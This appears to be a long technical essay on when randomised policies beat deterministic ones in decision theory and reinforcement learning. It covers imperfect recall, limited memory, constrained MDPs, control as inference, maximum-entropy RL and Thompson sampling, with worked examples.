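Yudkowsky grants an exception for rock-paper-scissors against a cleverer opponent who knows how the player chooses. If the player always makes the same move, the opponent wins every game. If the player chooses rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each, the opponent can always play paper and come out ahead by an average of 0.1 games per round. The player must choose all three moves with equal probability to prevent the opponent from gaining an advantage.

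Expected utility remains the standard here, but the requirement that p(s) stay the same fails, because the state of the world is the opponent's move, which changes with the player's mixture. Without such an opponent, randomising has no advantage. A player who believes that the other side will choose rock 34% of the time and paper and scissors 33% each does best by always playing paper, although the gain is only 0.01 per round.

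### Losing one's place

An agent with no opponent can also have reason to randomise. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver in a bar, planning the trip home. The first exit from the highway leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. A driver who takes neither ends up at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and the driver will not remember whether he has already passed one.

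A fixed rule has to be the same at both intersections. "Exit" yields 0 and "continue" yields 1, so no fixed rule gets the driver home. But if the driver continues with probability p at each intersection, the chance of getting home is p(1 − p) and the chance of ending at the motel is p². The expected value is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Even a fair coin yields 1.25.

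The driver must toss the coin afresh at each intersection. Tossing it once in the bar, to choose between "exit" and "continue" for the whole trip, only averages the payoffs of 0 and 1. With fresh tosses, the driver can act differently at the two intersections despite being unable to tell them apart. The formula contains p² because the same probability applies twice on one trip. Piccione and Rubinstein, following earlier work by Isbell, prove that a single expected-utility maximiser can gain from randomising only in problems of this kind. If the agent can never pass through the same decision point twice without knowing it, the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities at each point, and some fixed choice does at least as well as randomising. Ordinary forgetting, such as losing track of an earlier chance event, does not make randomising better than every fixed choice.

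The example is better known for a puzzle about what the driver should think on the road. With p = 2/3, the driver reaches the second intersection two-thirds as often as the first, so at any intersection there is a 60% chance that it is the first. If the driver now picks a new p for the rest of the trip, the best value is 1/3, which contradicts the plan made in the bar. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, answer that the considerations differ between planning and driving, but that there is no inconsistency. Piccione and Rubinstein describe one way to reconcile the two stages, in which the driver treats the choice at the other intersection as already settled. Exiting and continuing are then both worth 1.6. On this reading, the linearity argument still applies at an intersection, where randomising only breaks a tie, and the gain comes from having planned to randomise.

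A version of this problem also arises in reinforcement learning. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan study agents that have no memory and act only on their current observation. In one of their examples, two states look identical. In the first state, action A gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the second state, while action B gives −R and leaves the agent in place. In the second state, the effects of the two actions are swapped, so B gives R and moves the agent back to the first state. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the policies compare as follows.

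| Policy | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Always the same action, with the luckier start | −8 |
| Toss a fair coin at every step | 0 |
| Alternate A and B, with the unluckier start | 8 |
| See the true state and act on it | 10 |

Raising R can make the coin better than every fixed memoryless policy by any margin. The corner argument fails because the agent must use the same probabilities in both states. This restricts it to a curved subset of the polytope, and the best point in that subset need not be a corner. However, alternating between actions is also deterministic and easily beats the coin, and it requires the agent to remember only which action comes next.

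Singh and colleagues also found that, in such problems, there may be no single memoryless policy that is best for every observation at once. In another of their examples, choosing A more often at one observation raises the value of a second observation but lowers the value of a third. "Optimal" is then not fully defined until someone decides how much weight to give each observation.

### Icard's two reasons to randomise

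Icard gives two reasons to randomise even when the world does not react to the agent's choice. The first is that thinking takes time, and an agent that has run out of time should take the best option it has found, which may involve randomising. A football player taking a penalty has no time to work out a probability for each of the goalkeeper's moves, but can choose a side at random and be sure that the goalkeeper guesses wrong half the time.

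Icard treats exploration in the same way. A diner who sometimes tries a new dish gives up a reliable meal for the chance of better ones later. A diner with a prior over every dish and unlimited time to calculate could plan an ideal deterministic sequence of orders. Such plans are usually far too hard to compute, so simple random rules such as Thompson sampling remain attractive.

The other reason is limited memory, which matters even if thinking takes no effort. Icard illustrates it with a result by Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover. A coin lands heads with probability either 0.99 or 0.9, each equally likely beforehand, and an observer guesses which after every toss. The observer has only two mental states, one for each guess. The best deterministic rule starts with 0.99 and switches permanently to 0.9 at the first tails. It is right 68% of the time after 100 tosses and 57% after 200, and by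 500 it is hardly better than chance, because even the 0.99 coin has almost certainly landed tails by then. A better rule also switches to 0.9 at tails, but returns to 0.99 with probability about 0.03 after each heads. It stays right about 77% of the time however long the tosses continue. Choosing at random among deterministic two-state rules could not match that, since after 500 tosses all of them are close to chance.

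Limited memory can also make random behaviour better in the stop-sign problem. Suppose the driver meets 35 signs and wear on the car compounds, so that stopping K times costs 1.1 to the power K. The ideal plan is to stop at 32 signs and skip three, for an expected cost of 27.1, but a driver who cannot remember earlier stops cannot follow it. Always stopping costs 28.1, while skipping each sign with probability 0.1 has an expected cost of about 27.4, so randomising recovers most of the benefit of memory.

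Icard finds something similar in pigeons. In experiments by Machado, birds pecked left and right keys and were more likely to get food the more evenly they produced all sequences of a given length. They learned to alternate when the length was one, and to peck left twice and then right twice when it was two. At length three, the best fixed pattern is eight pecks long, and none of the birds learned it. Instead, nearly all of them came to peck in a way that was statistically indistinguishable from coin tossing, which is the best alternative when a bird cannot manage the pattern.

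Limits on computing time, by contrast, give little reason to randomise. Most researchers believe that any problem a randomised algorithm can solve in a feasible number of steps also has a feasible deterministic algorithm, a conjecture known as P = BPP. Icard concludes that even an ideal reasoner designing an agent with limited memory would sometimes strictly prefer a random one, and that some random agents can be improved only by giving them more memory. This does not contradict the theorem, because an agent with enough memory can still do as well without randomising. But all real agents have limited memory, so the theorem's conditions are unusual in practice.

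### A limit on average cost

Constraints can make randomising useful to an agent that sees and remembers everything. Suppose Alice's first bar costs 10 an evening and gives a reward of 0.2, while the second is free and gives no reward. If she may spend at most 5.5 an evening on average, she does best by going to the first bar as often as she can afford, which is 55% of the time. Her habit is now the optimum of an ordinary reward-maximising problem with a budget. No fixed choice does as well, because always going to the first bar would exceed the budget and always going to the second would earn no reward.

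Geometrically, the budget cuts the polytope and creates new corners partway along its edges, where the policies are random. Little randomness is needed. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that with K limits on long-run average cost, an agent needs to randomise in at most K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* similarly shows that, with discounted rewards, M constraints require at most M actions beyond those of a deterministic policy.

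Alice could also do without the coin. She could keep count and go to the first bar on 11 of every 20 evenings. Or she could use a source of chance in her environment, and go there whenever the temperature at sunset is in the lower 55% of its usual distribution. Feinberg and Piunovskiy prove a general version of this for environments whose own randomness is "atomless", meaning that no single outcome has positive probability. For every random policy in such an environment, some deterministic policy performs equally well, even under several constraints.

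Without such help, requiring a deterministic policy can make the problem harder to solve. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* notes that finding the best one is NP-hard with even a single constraint, so no fast exact method is known. In the average-cost problem, a linear program finds the best stochastic policy. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* describes an efficient way to find a deterministic policy that is close to the best.

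### Breakfast with a memory

A defender of the standard view can agree that Bob would be less happy if he ate eggs every day, but would say the mistake is to give eggs a fixed reward when their appeal depends on what he ate before. Suppose eggs are worth 5 on the morning after porridge, 4 on the second morning in a row and 1 from then on, and porridge is worth 2 after eggs and 0 after porridge. If the state includes his recent meals, the problem is a standard Markov decision process.

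| Bob's rule | Share of eggs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eggs every day | 100% | 1.00 |
| Choose at random each day, 60/40 | 60% | 2.47 |
| Alternate eggs and porridge | 50% | 3.50 |
| Eggs, eggs, porridge, repeated | 67% | 3.67 |

The repeating pattern is optimal, so a deterministic policy produces variety without errors or a taste for randomness. If Bob could not remember his recent breakfasts, he would be like the absent-minded driver. With these rewards, his best rule would be to choose eggs with 61% probability each morning, which is almost exactly the habit that Tolpin and Dobkin describe.

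A diary of Bob's meals could help decide between the explanations. If he follows the repeating pattern, he never has porridge two days running. If he draws each breakfast independently from a 60/40 distribution, he has porridge on both days in 16% of consecutive pairs.

But a defender could also include Bob's mood in the state. If he wakes up wanting eggs on 60% of mornings and porridge on the rest, independently from day to day, then "eat what you feel like" is a deterministic policy, and his diary would look like a series of biased coin tosses. Tolpin and Dobkin's own account of Alice, who wants a crowd on some evenings and a book on others, fits this description. Anyone free to add hidden variables after the fact can describe almost any behaviour as a deterministic optimum. To test the standard view on Bob's breakfasts, its defenders would have to say beforehand which variables belong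 to the state.

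## The view that optimal behaviour is a distribution conditioned on success

Researchers who treat control as inference keep the states, actions and rewards of the standard problem, which is to find the actions that maximise future reward. They instead assume that the agent will succeed and work out which actions it most likely took, as *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) describes. The answer is usually a probability for each action, and they take this distribution to be the optimal policy.

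The idea goes back to Rudolf Kalman, who showed in 1960 that an algorithm for estimating hidden quantities also solves certain control problems. In 2003 Hagai Attias fixed a start state, a goal state and a number of steps, and inferred the most probable actions in between. Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, objected that the number of steps was arbitrary and that the most probable actions might not maximise expected return. Emanuel Todorov found a class of control problems whose equations become linear when written in terms of exponentials of value, and Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, reformulated these problems as minimising a KL divergence. Brian Ziebart worked on the inverse problem of inferring people's rewards from their behaviour.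 Levine combines these approaches in one model.

### Success as evidence

Levine attaches an optimality variable to every step. This is an invented yes-or-no event, "this step was optimal", whose probability grows exponentially with the reward:

P(step is optimal | s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/T)

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or negative. Subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward ensures this.

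A driver has three routes home, with delays of 1, 2 and 4. The rewards are −1, −2 and −4, and at temperature 1 the routes count as optimal with probabilities 37%, 14% and 2%. If the driver picks a route at random and later mentions only that the trip was optimal, Bayes's rule gives a probability of 70.5% that it was the first route, 26% the second and 3.5% the third. These are also the softmax probabilities for the three rewards.

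In a longer task, Levine conditions on every step being optimal. Multiplying the exponentials adds up the rewards, so the probability of a whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, is proportional to

P(the trajectory's chance events) × exp(its total reward/T)

If the environment is deterministic, the first factor is the same for every possible trajectory. The trajectory with the highest total reward is then the most probable, and the others become exponentially less probable as their total reward decreases.

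### Working backwards

Levine computes backward messages, starting from the last step, because listing every trajectory would take too long in most tasks. The message β(s, a) is the probability that every step from now on is optimal, given that the agent takes action a in state s. At the last step it is exp(r(s, a)/T). At an earlier step it is exp(r(s, a)/T) times the average of β(s′) over the possible next states s′, where β(s′) is the average of β(s′, a′) over the actions a′ available in s′. The optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to its message.

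Taking logarithms turns the messages into values. Let Q(s, a) be T times the logarithm of the message for an action, and V(s) the corresponding value of a state. Leaving out a constant, they satisfy

V(s) = T × ln[the sum over a of exp(Q(s, a)/T)]

In standard theory, the value of a state is the largest Q(s, a) over all actions, where Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. Here a log-sum-exp replaces the maximum. For the driver's three routes, the maximum is −1 and the log-sum-exp at temperature 1 is −0.65, because the other two routes also add value. At temperature 0.1 it is −1.00, because they add almost nothing.

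### Optimism about chance

The method has a problem when the environment is random. Suppose the driver can now take one of two roads. The main road always costs 3. The shortcut costs nothing if a gate is open, which happens one time in ten, and 10 if it is closed. The shortcut's expected cost is 9, so the main road is much better.

Exact conditioning favours the short cut. The message for the main road is e⁻³, or about 0.05. The message for the short cut is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.10, nearly all from the case where the gate is open. The driver therefore takes the short cut on 67% of trips. In the model, the gate is open on 99.96% of the optimal trips that use the short cut.

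This is the mistake that Tolpin and Dobkin criticised in the story of the two bars, since the driver has to choose a road before knowing about the gate. Levine explains the error as an assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics as well as its own actions. The equation for Q shows where the assumption enters:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + T × ln[the average of exp(V(s′)/T)]

The exponential gives the best outcomes far more weight than their probabilities justify. Rawat calls this optimism an artifact of exact inference.

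Lowering the temperature makes it worse. At temperature 0.5, the driver takes the short cut on 98% of trips. As the temperature approaches zero, that share approaches 100%, because only the best possible outcome counts. So exact conditioning becomes reward maximisation at zero temperature only if the environment is deterministic.

### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine fixes this by letting only the policy change under the assumption of success. The gate still opens one time in ten, as it does in reality, and the driver looks for the policy whose distribution over trajectories is closest, in KL divergence, to the distribution conditioned on success. This is a form of variational inference, which approximates a distribution by the nearest member of a restricted family.

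With the dynamics fixed, their probabilities cancel out of the divergence. Minimising it is then the same as maximising

expected total reward + T × [the expected sum of the policy's entropies at each step]

which is the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. At temperature 1, the best policy for the driver takes the short cut on 0.25% of trips and scores −3.00, whereas the 67% policy scores −6.37. Even the best policy has a divergence of 1.10 from the exact posterior, because no choice of road can open the gate.

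In a longer task, the repair replaces the optimistic equation for Q with an ordinary average. Together with the log-sum-exp, and with the discount factor put back in, this gives the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × [the average of V(s′)]

V(s) = T × ln[the sum over a of exp(Q(s, a)/T)]

The optimal policy takes action a with probability exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/T). The table shows the results of applying these equations to Rawat's machine, except that the owner can now replace a good machine as well as a worn one. The returns leave out the entropy bonus.

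| Temperature | Chance of replacing a worn machine | Chance of replacing a good machine | Expected return, starting with a worn machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 24% | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 10% | 3.27 |
| 0.1 | 90% | under 0.01% | 4.22 |
| Limit of zero | 100% | 0% | 4.31 |

At temperature 1, the owner discards nearly a quarter of the good machines and does little better than an owner who never replaces a machine, whose return is 2.00. The repaired method becomes reward maximisation as the temperature falls to zero.

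This repair weakens the view, however. If optimal behaviour were whatever one infers from success, it would be the exact posterior. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, observe that maximising the likelihood of success directly leads to risk-seeking behaviour. Having to maximise a lower bound on it instead suggests to them that the likelihood "is not what we actually want to maximize". The driver becomes sensible through a restriction based on the fact that drivers do not control gates. The restriction is justified, but conditioning on success does not supply that causal fact.

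Ziebart's work offers some independent support for the repaired version. He and his colleagues derived the same algorithm from a maximum entropy principle that respects causal order. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) derives a family of policies that differ in how much they seek or avoid risk, and the exact posterior corresponds to one setting of the risk parameter. On that reading, exact conditioning is a legitimate policy for an unusually risk-seeking agent.

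### What the view explains

The standard theory identifies the best policy but provides little information about the others. Control as inference gives every course of action a probability, so one that is slightly worse than the best is slightly less likely, and a terrible one is very unlikely. Levine describes an experiment by Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues with a simulated four-legged robot, whose reward depended on its speed but not its direction. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the robot to run in one arbitrary direction, whereas the maximum-entropy policy makes it run in any direction with equal probability. This makes the maximum-entropy policy a better starting point for later training on a particular direction.

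The graded probabilities are also useful for inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. If the observer assumes strict reward maximisation, one trip by the second route rules out every set of rewards in which the first route is better. Under the softmax rule, one trip by the second route is only weak evidence against those rewards. The observer looks for the rewards that make the whole record of trips most probable, using the same equations the driver would use to plan. Rawat describes finding a policy from rewards and finding rewards from behaviour as two queries in the same model. Researchers have used the method to forecast people's movements and to help robots infer what a person is trying to do.

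Economists derive the same formulas from different assumptions. In the models that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers, each option has a random extra utility that the person knows and the observer does not, and the person always picks the best option. If the extra utilities follow an extreme-value distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on one side, the choices the observer sees follow the softmax rule exactly, and the person's values obey the soft Bellman equation. This weakens the behavioural evidence for control as inference, because a strict maximiser with hidden, changing preferences, like Bob, who wants eggs some mornings and porridge on others, produces the same record of choices as someone who randomises.

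Eysenbach and Levine point to a large literature on probability matching, in which people and animals choose options in proportion to how rewarding they are. They cite studies of ants, bees, fish, ducks and pigeons, and a comparison by Charles Gallistel in which Yale students nearly always matched and rats almost always maximised. Matching reduces accuracy, as it did for the randomised predictor that Yudkowsky criticised.

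Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning does not generally predict matching. With payoffs of 0.7 and 0.3, the softmax rule at temperature 1 chooses the better side only 60% of the time. Matching these payoffs requires a temperature of 0.47, while matching payoffs of 0.9 and 0.1 requires a temperature of 0.36. A single temperature works for every task only if the reward is the logarithm of the payoff probability. Eysenbach and Levine say that the root cause of matching is an open question, and the experiments show that people randomise, but not that they are right to do so.

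The framework has also produced successful algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018 for tasks with continuous actions. But Eysenbach and Levine note that many papers train a stochastic policy with such a method and then report the performance of its deterministic version. Researchers who do this treat the randomness as an aid to training, as the standard view would.

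### Active inference

Active inference, a related theory from neuroscience, represents preferences as a distribution over outcomes. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent with a target distribution over states. For each sequence of actions, the agent predicts which states will follow and computes the KL divergence of that prediction from the target, preferring sequences with a small divergence. When the agent cannot observe the state directly, it also avoids states that would give ambiguous observations. This objective includes the entropy of future states, whereas maximum-entropy reinforcement learning uses the entropy of the agent's actions.

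If Alice's target is 55% for the first bar and 45% for the second, and she always reaches the bar she sets out for, the standard scheme gives the two actions probabilities of 55% and 45%. In the version that Da Costa and colleagues analyse, she takes the more probable action, so she goes to the first bar every night. She would have to sample her action from these probabilities to reproduce her habit, which the theory also allows.

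Da Costa and colleagues prove that active inference maximises expected reward under these conditions:

- The agent knows the reward function and the transition probabilities.
- It infers the current state exactly from what it observes.
- Its target distribution is the softmax of the rewards in the limit of zero temperature, so that only the most rewarding states have any probability.
- It plans only one step ahead, or it uses a recursive scheme known as sophisticated inference, which works for any finite number of steps.

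The last condition is needed because the standard scheme scores an action by adding up the sequences that begin with it, including ones the agent would abandon once it saw the state it had reached. Sophisticated inference assumes that the agent will choose well at each later step, as ordinary planning does. When several actions maximise reward, the agent picks those that leave the future states most varied. The third condition removes the spread from the preferences, so the theorem doesn't support a broad target distribution and shows only that the theory can reproduce the standard answer.

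### Why an exponential?

The most serious objection is that the formula linking rewards to success is stipulated. Levine concedes that it might at first seem "a peculiar and arbitrary choice", but defends it on the grounds that the resulting posterior has a natural form. Rawat calls it a modelling assumption chosen so that the posterior matches entropy-regularised reinforcement learning. If so, the model cannot also be evidence that this kind of reinforcement learning is correct. Rawat compares the framework to a mathematical language that reveals connections between methods without deriving them from first principles.

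A better defence of the exponential starts from the requirement that the agent succeed at every step. If the probability of doing so must depend only on the total reward, the function linking reward to the probability of success has to turn sums into products. Among continuous functions that are never zero, only exponentials do this, so only the temperature remains free.

Toussaint and Storkey avoid the exponential by changing what counts as success. In their model, a task ends at step t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ. Only the last step can succeed, and its probability of success is its reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The chance of success is then (1 − γ) times the expected return, so maximising the likelihood of success also maximises expected return, even in a random environment.

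Toussaint and Storkey's method reaches a deterministic policy by repeated inference. Take two buttons that succeed with probability 0.55 and 0.45, and an agent that starts by choosing between them at random. Conditioning on success raises the first button's probability to 55%. If the agent adopts that as its new policy and conditions again, the probability rises to 60%. After ten rounds it is 88%, and it continues towards 100%. Their experiments use a faster update that goes straight to the better action. Whether inference gives a stochastic or a deterministic policy therefore depends on how the modeller defines success and on whether the agent stops after one round.

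Other researchers use still other links. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that the cross-entropy method, a common planning technique, uses a threshold instead of an exponential, and *Follow the Winners* (2026) weights trajectories by their rank within a sample. The choice of link can greatly affect performance. In *Not all uncertainty is alike*, Piray (2026) simulated an agent choosing among four options with noisy payoffs that drift over time. With a sigmoid link, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1, the agent lost 39 units of reward compared with always picking the best option. With the exponential it lost 164, while an agent that never explored lost 59. Piray attributes the failure to noise cancelling out of the exponential version. But the exponential agent ran only at temperature 1, and a higher temperature would also have reduced its excessive exploration.

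The temperature can also be hard to choose in practice. Abdolmaleki and colleagues penalise a policy for its KL divergence from the previous one, as developers also do when fine-tuning language models. They had trouble finding the right temperature because the reward and the penalty are "on an arbitrary relative scale". They therefore limit how far the policy may move in each update and compute the temperature from that limit. This makes tuning easier, but someone still has to choose the limit.

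A fixed scale for the rewards would also determine the temperature. Levine suggests treating a reward as the logarithm of the probability of some event, which might make rewards easier to design. If designers knew those probabilities, the scale would no longer be arbitrary. But the rewards for Rawat's machine, 1, 0.2 and −0.5, look more like profits and costs, and the owner can't work out from them whether to replace worn machines 49% or 90% of the time.

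The probabilities also depend on how the designer lists the actions. If the list includes the driver's second route twice, under two names, the first route's share drops from 70.5% to 56%. A reward maximiser would still take the first route every time. The designer can correct for the duplicate by giving each entry half the route's prior probability, but only after noticing that both entries are the same route.

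Eysenbach and Levine accept that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, unlike expected utility, is not founded on axioms of rational choice. They look instead for problems that it solves optimally. In one, a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and in the right jar with probability 0.2, and an agent uses the same policy for each look until it finds the cookie. An agent that always looks left never finds a cookie that is in the right jar. The best policy chooses each jar in proportion to the square root of the probability that it holds the cookie, so it looks left two-thirds of the time and needs 1.8 looks on average. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning produces this policy if the reward for each jar is half the logarithm of that probability.

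The result gives a reason to act randomly, but only if the agent forgets where it has looked. An agent with a memory could look left and then right, needing only 1.2 looks on average. A forgetful agent that matches the jars' 80/20 probabilities exactly needs 2.0, the same as one that tosses a fair coin. Eysenbach and Levine also acknowledge that their general proof shows that a suitable reward function exists, but not how to find it. A later paper, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), adds that the method guarantees a minimum level of performance when an adversary can alter the rewards or the dynamics within certain limits.

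In the cookie problem, the agent at least knows the probabilities. When it has to learn how the world works, neither control as inference nor standard active inference is reliable. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) proves that in some environments the softmax versions of both methods keep losing reward at a constant rate however long they run.

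## The view that randomness expresses uncertainty about what is best

An agent that does not know which action is best has a reason to vary its actions, even if it does not value variety for its own sake. On this view, the probabilities in a policy measure the agent's uncertainty, so they should become less even as it learns. The agent may be uncertain about how the world works, which reward it will face, or what it or its user prefers. Some of these kinds of uncertainty give a much stronger reason to act at random than others.

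### Thompson sampling

In 1933 William Thompson proposed a way of assigning patients to treatments with unknown cure rates. Before each patient, the doctor draws a possible cure rate for every treatment from the posterior and gives the treatment with the highest draw. The doctor therefore chooses each treatment with the posterior probability that it is the best. After seeing the outcome, the doctor updates the posterior.

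Suppose an old treatment has cured 6 of 10 patients, a new one is untried, and all cure rates were equally likely beforehand. The expected cure rates are 58% for the old treatment and 50% for the new one. The new one still has a 42% chance of being better, so the next patient gets it with that probability. That probability rises to 64% if the new treatment works and falls to 19% if it fails. A softmax rule would use only the two expected rates, so it would not distinguish a 50% rate based on a thousand patients from one based on none.

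In a task with many steps, the agent draws a complete Markov decision process from its posterior at the start of each episode (one run of the task) and follows an optimal policy for it until the episode ends. That policy can be deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the draw. In *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, Goo and Hong (2026) measure the method by its regret, the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the best policy from the start. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, they prove that expected regret over K episodes grows no faster than √(SAH³K), apart from logarithmic factors and a smaller term. This holds for every prior, and no algorithm can improve on the rate for the hardest priors. The average regret per episode shrinks towards zero because √K grows more slowly than K.

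This does not make the randomness itself optimal. Treating the agent's current belief as the state turns learning into an ordinary planning problem, so some deterministic plan does at least as well as any random one, as with Icard's diner. Thompson sampling does not search for that plan. It "merely draws a single sample and acts greedily" (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025). Their paper, *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, derives a policy that plans ahead to minimise the sum of squared expected regrets. In simulations with one known and one unknown option, this policy lost substantially less reward than Thompson sampling.

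### What exponentiated reward leaves out

In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) use a simple problem to criticise control as inference. An agent chooses repeatedly among N actions. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the two cases are equally likely. Trying action 2 once reveals which case holds. Every other action pays 0.999.

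| Method | How it treats action 2 | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible plan | Tries it immediately | 1.5 |
| Thompson sampling | Tries it with probability 1/2 each round until it knows | 2 |
| K-learning | Adds a bonus for uncertainty | At most 2.2 |
| Soft Q-learning | Uses only its average reward, 0 | Grows with N |

Soft Q-learning applies the softmax rule to expected rewards. At temperature 1, it tries action 2 only 4% of the time with ten actions and 0.4% of the time with a hundred. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 reduces the ten-action figure to about 1 in 200,000. Even at the best temperature, which is infinitely high, regret grows in proportion to N. The softmax rule puts most of its probability on the actions that pay 0.999, which Thompson sampling never picks because none of them can be the best.

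To fix this, O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend K-learning, which averages the exponentials over what the agent does not know. At temperature 1, this gives action 2 a value of ln(½e² + ½e⁻²), or 1.33, which is higher than the value of action 1. The same averaging misled the driver who hoped for an open gate. It helps here because one try permanently removes the agent's uncertainty, whereas the gate closes on nine trips in ten no matter how often the driver has seen it.

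O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that softmax methods work very well where exploration is not the bottleneck. Their criticism therefore applies to the use of control as inference for learning. It does not show that the method fails when the agent already knows its environment, the case Levine's derivation covers.

### Doubts about whole plans

The probability that each single action is best can also mislead, as a chain of states shows. At every state the agent can leave without penalty or move right for a tiny penalty. The last state gives a reward of 1 or −1, with equal probability, and the agent can find out which only by getting there. The best plan is either to leave immediately or to go all the way.

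At every state there is a 50% chance that moving right is the best action. An agent that tosses a coin at each state will usually stop partway, which cannot be the best plan in either case. With ten such choices, it reaches the end about once in 1,024 episodes. An agent that uses Thompson sampling takes two episodes on average to reach the end, because it draws one plan and keeps to it.

Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, repair control as inference by changing what "optimal" means for a state and action. They call the pair optimal if the unknown optimal policy would visit that state and take that action there. In the chain, the probability of this is 50% for moving right, both at the start and at every later state. It is zero for leaving at a later state, since an optimal policy that got that far would continue.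 An agent that follows these probabilities tosses a coin once, at the start, and then sticks to the result. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that, on average, Thompson sampling visits each state and takes each action there with these same probabilities.

Computing them exactly is intractable in most problems, so the paper introduces an approximation called VAPOR. Let λ(s, a) be the probability of visiting a state and taking an action there, r̄(s, a) the expected reward, and σ(s, a) a measure of the agent's uncertainty about it. VAPOR chooses the achievable λ that maximises

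[the sum over all steps, states and actions of λ(s, a) × (r̄(s, a) + σ(s, a) × √(−2 ln λ(s, a)))]

The bonus for rarely visited state-action pairs spreads the policy over more actions. If σ is zero everywhere, the bonus disappears and only expected reward remains. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the entropy bonus stays however much the agent knows.

Tarbouriech and colleagues proved that, for episodes of L steps and T steps in total, VAPOR's regret grows no faster than L√(SAT), again ignoring logarithms. Their proof assumes independent priors over bounded average rewards and a standard family of priors over transitions. The bound was within a factor of √L of the best possible and matched the best bound then known for Thompson sampling. Goo and Hong have since removed that factor for Thompson sampling, without restricting the prior.

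The 2023 experiments included DeepSea, a grid in which the agent finds the reward only by moving right at every step. For methods that randomise each action separately, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the size of the grid. VAPOR learned faster than Thompson sampling and K-learning as the grid grew. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version of VAPOR built on a neural network reached the peak score of a standard agent in about half as many frames, and it needed about a third fewer frames than the same agent with a fixed entropy bonus.

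*EUBRL* (2025) also builds the agent's uncertainty into the inference model, by adding a yes-or-no variable for it alongside the optimality variable. When the agent is unsure about an action, the method gives more weight to exploring it and less to its estimated reward.

### Hidden and changing rewards

Eysenbach and Levine consider an agent that knows how the world works but not which task it has to complete. One of their examples is a physician who sees a patient until a treatment works and wants as few visits as possible. Suppose illness i has probability pᵢ and the physician prescribes its treatment with probability πᵢ at every visit. The expected number of visits is the sum of pᵢ/πᵢ. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one treatment to another must not change this sum, so pᵢ/πᵢ² must be the same for every illness. Each πᵢ is therefore proportional to the square root of pᵢ,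 as in the search for a cookie in two jars.

If three illnesses have probabilities in the ratio 36:9:4, the physician should prescribe the treatments in the ratio 6:3:2, and the patient needs 2.5 visits on average. If the physician keeps notes and never repeats a failed treatment, the average falls to 1.3. Eysenbach and Levine describe the physician as recommending "another medication" after a failure, but the policy they optimise can prescribe the same one again.

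For tasks with many steps, their result has these conditions:

- The agent uses the same policy on every attempt until it succeeds.
- Success means reproducing a particular trajectory that the agent does not know.
- Some policy can produce trajectories in proportion to the square roots of their probabilities of being the target.

The 2019 paper also proves that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is equivalent to a game against an adversary who changes the rewards. Suppose two actions have rewards of 2 and 1. The adversary chooses any probabilities q for the actions and adds −ln q(a) to the reward for each one. If the player always takes the first action, the adversary sets q = 1 for that action, which adds nothing to its reward, and the player gets only 2. The maximum-entropy policy at temperature 1 takes the first action 73% of the time and gets an average reward of at least 2.31 whatever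 the adversary does.

Unusually for an adversary, this one never lowers a reward below its original value, because −ln q(a) is never negative. Without an adversary, the random policy earns 1.73, compared with 2 for always taking the better action. The theorem therefore gives a reason to randomise only to someone who expects the rewards to vary in this way.

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* extends the result to changes in the environment, but under more conditions. The agent must train on a pessimistic version of the reward, which combines the logarithm of the original reward with a bonus for unpredictable next states. The original rewards must be positive, and the theorem guarantees only a lower bound on performance. The range of changes the theorem covers grows with the entropy of the policy, so a small entropy bonus gives little protection. The paper leaves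 open whether the guarantee applies to the kinds of disturbance usually studied in other work on robust control.

Its experiments show the benefit more intuitively. In one task, a simulated robot learned to insert a peg in a hole, and the experimenters then moved the hole to the worst position they could find within a set distance. The ordinary and maximum-entropy policies both succeeded nearly every time when the hole moved slightly. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the maximum-entropy policy worked, and beyond that neither did. In another task, the experimenters added an obstacle after training. The ordinary policy always took the same route and nearly always hit the obstacle, while the random maximum-entropy policy often went around it.

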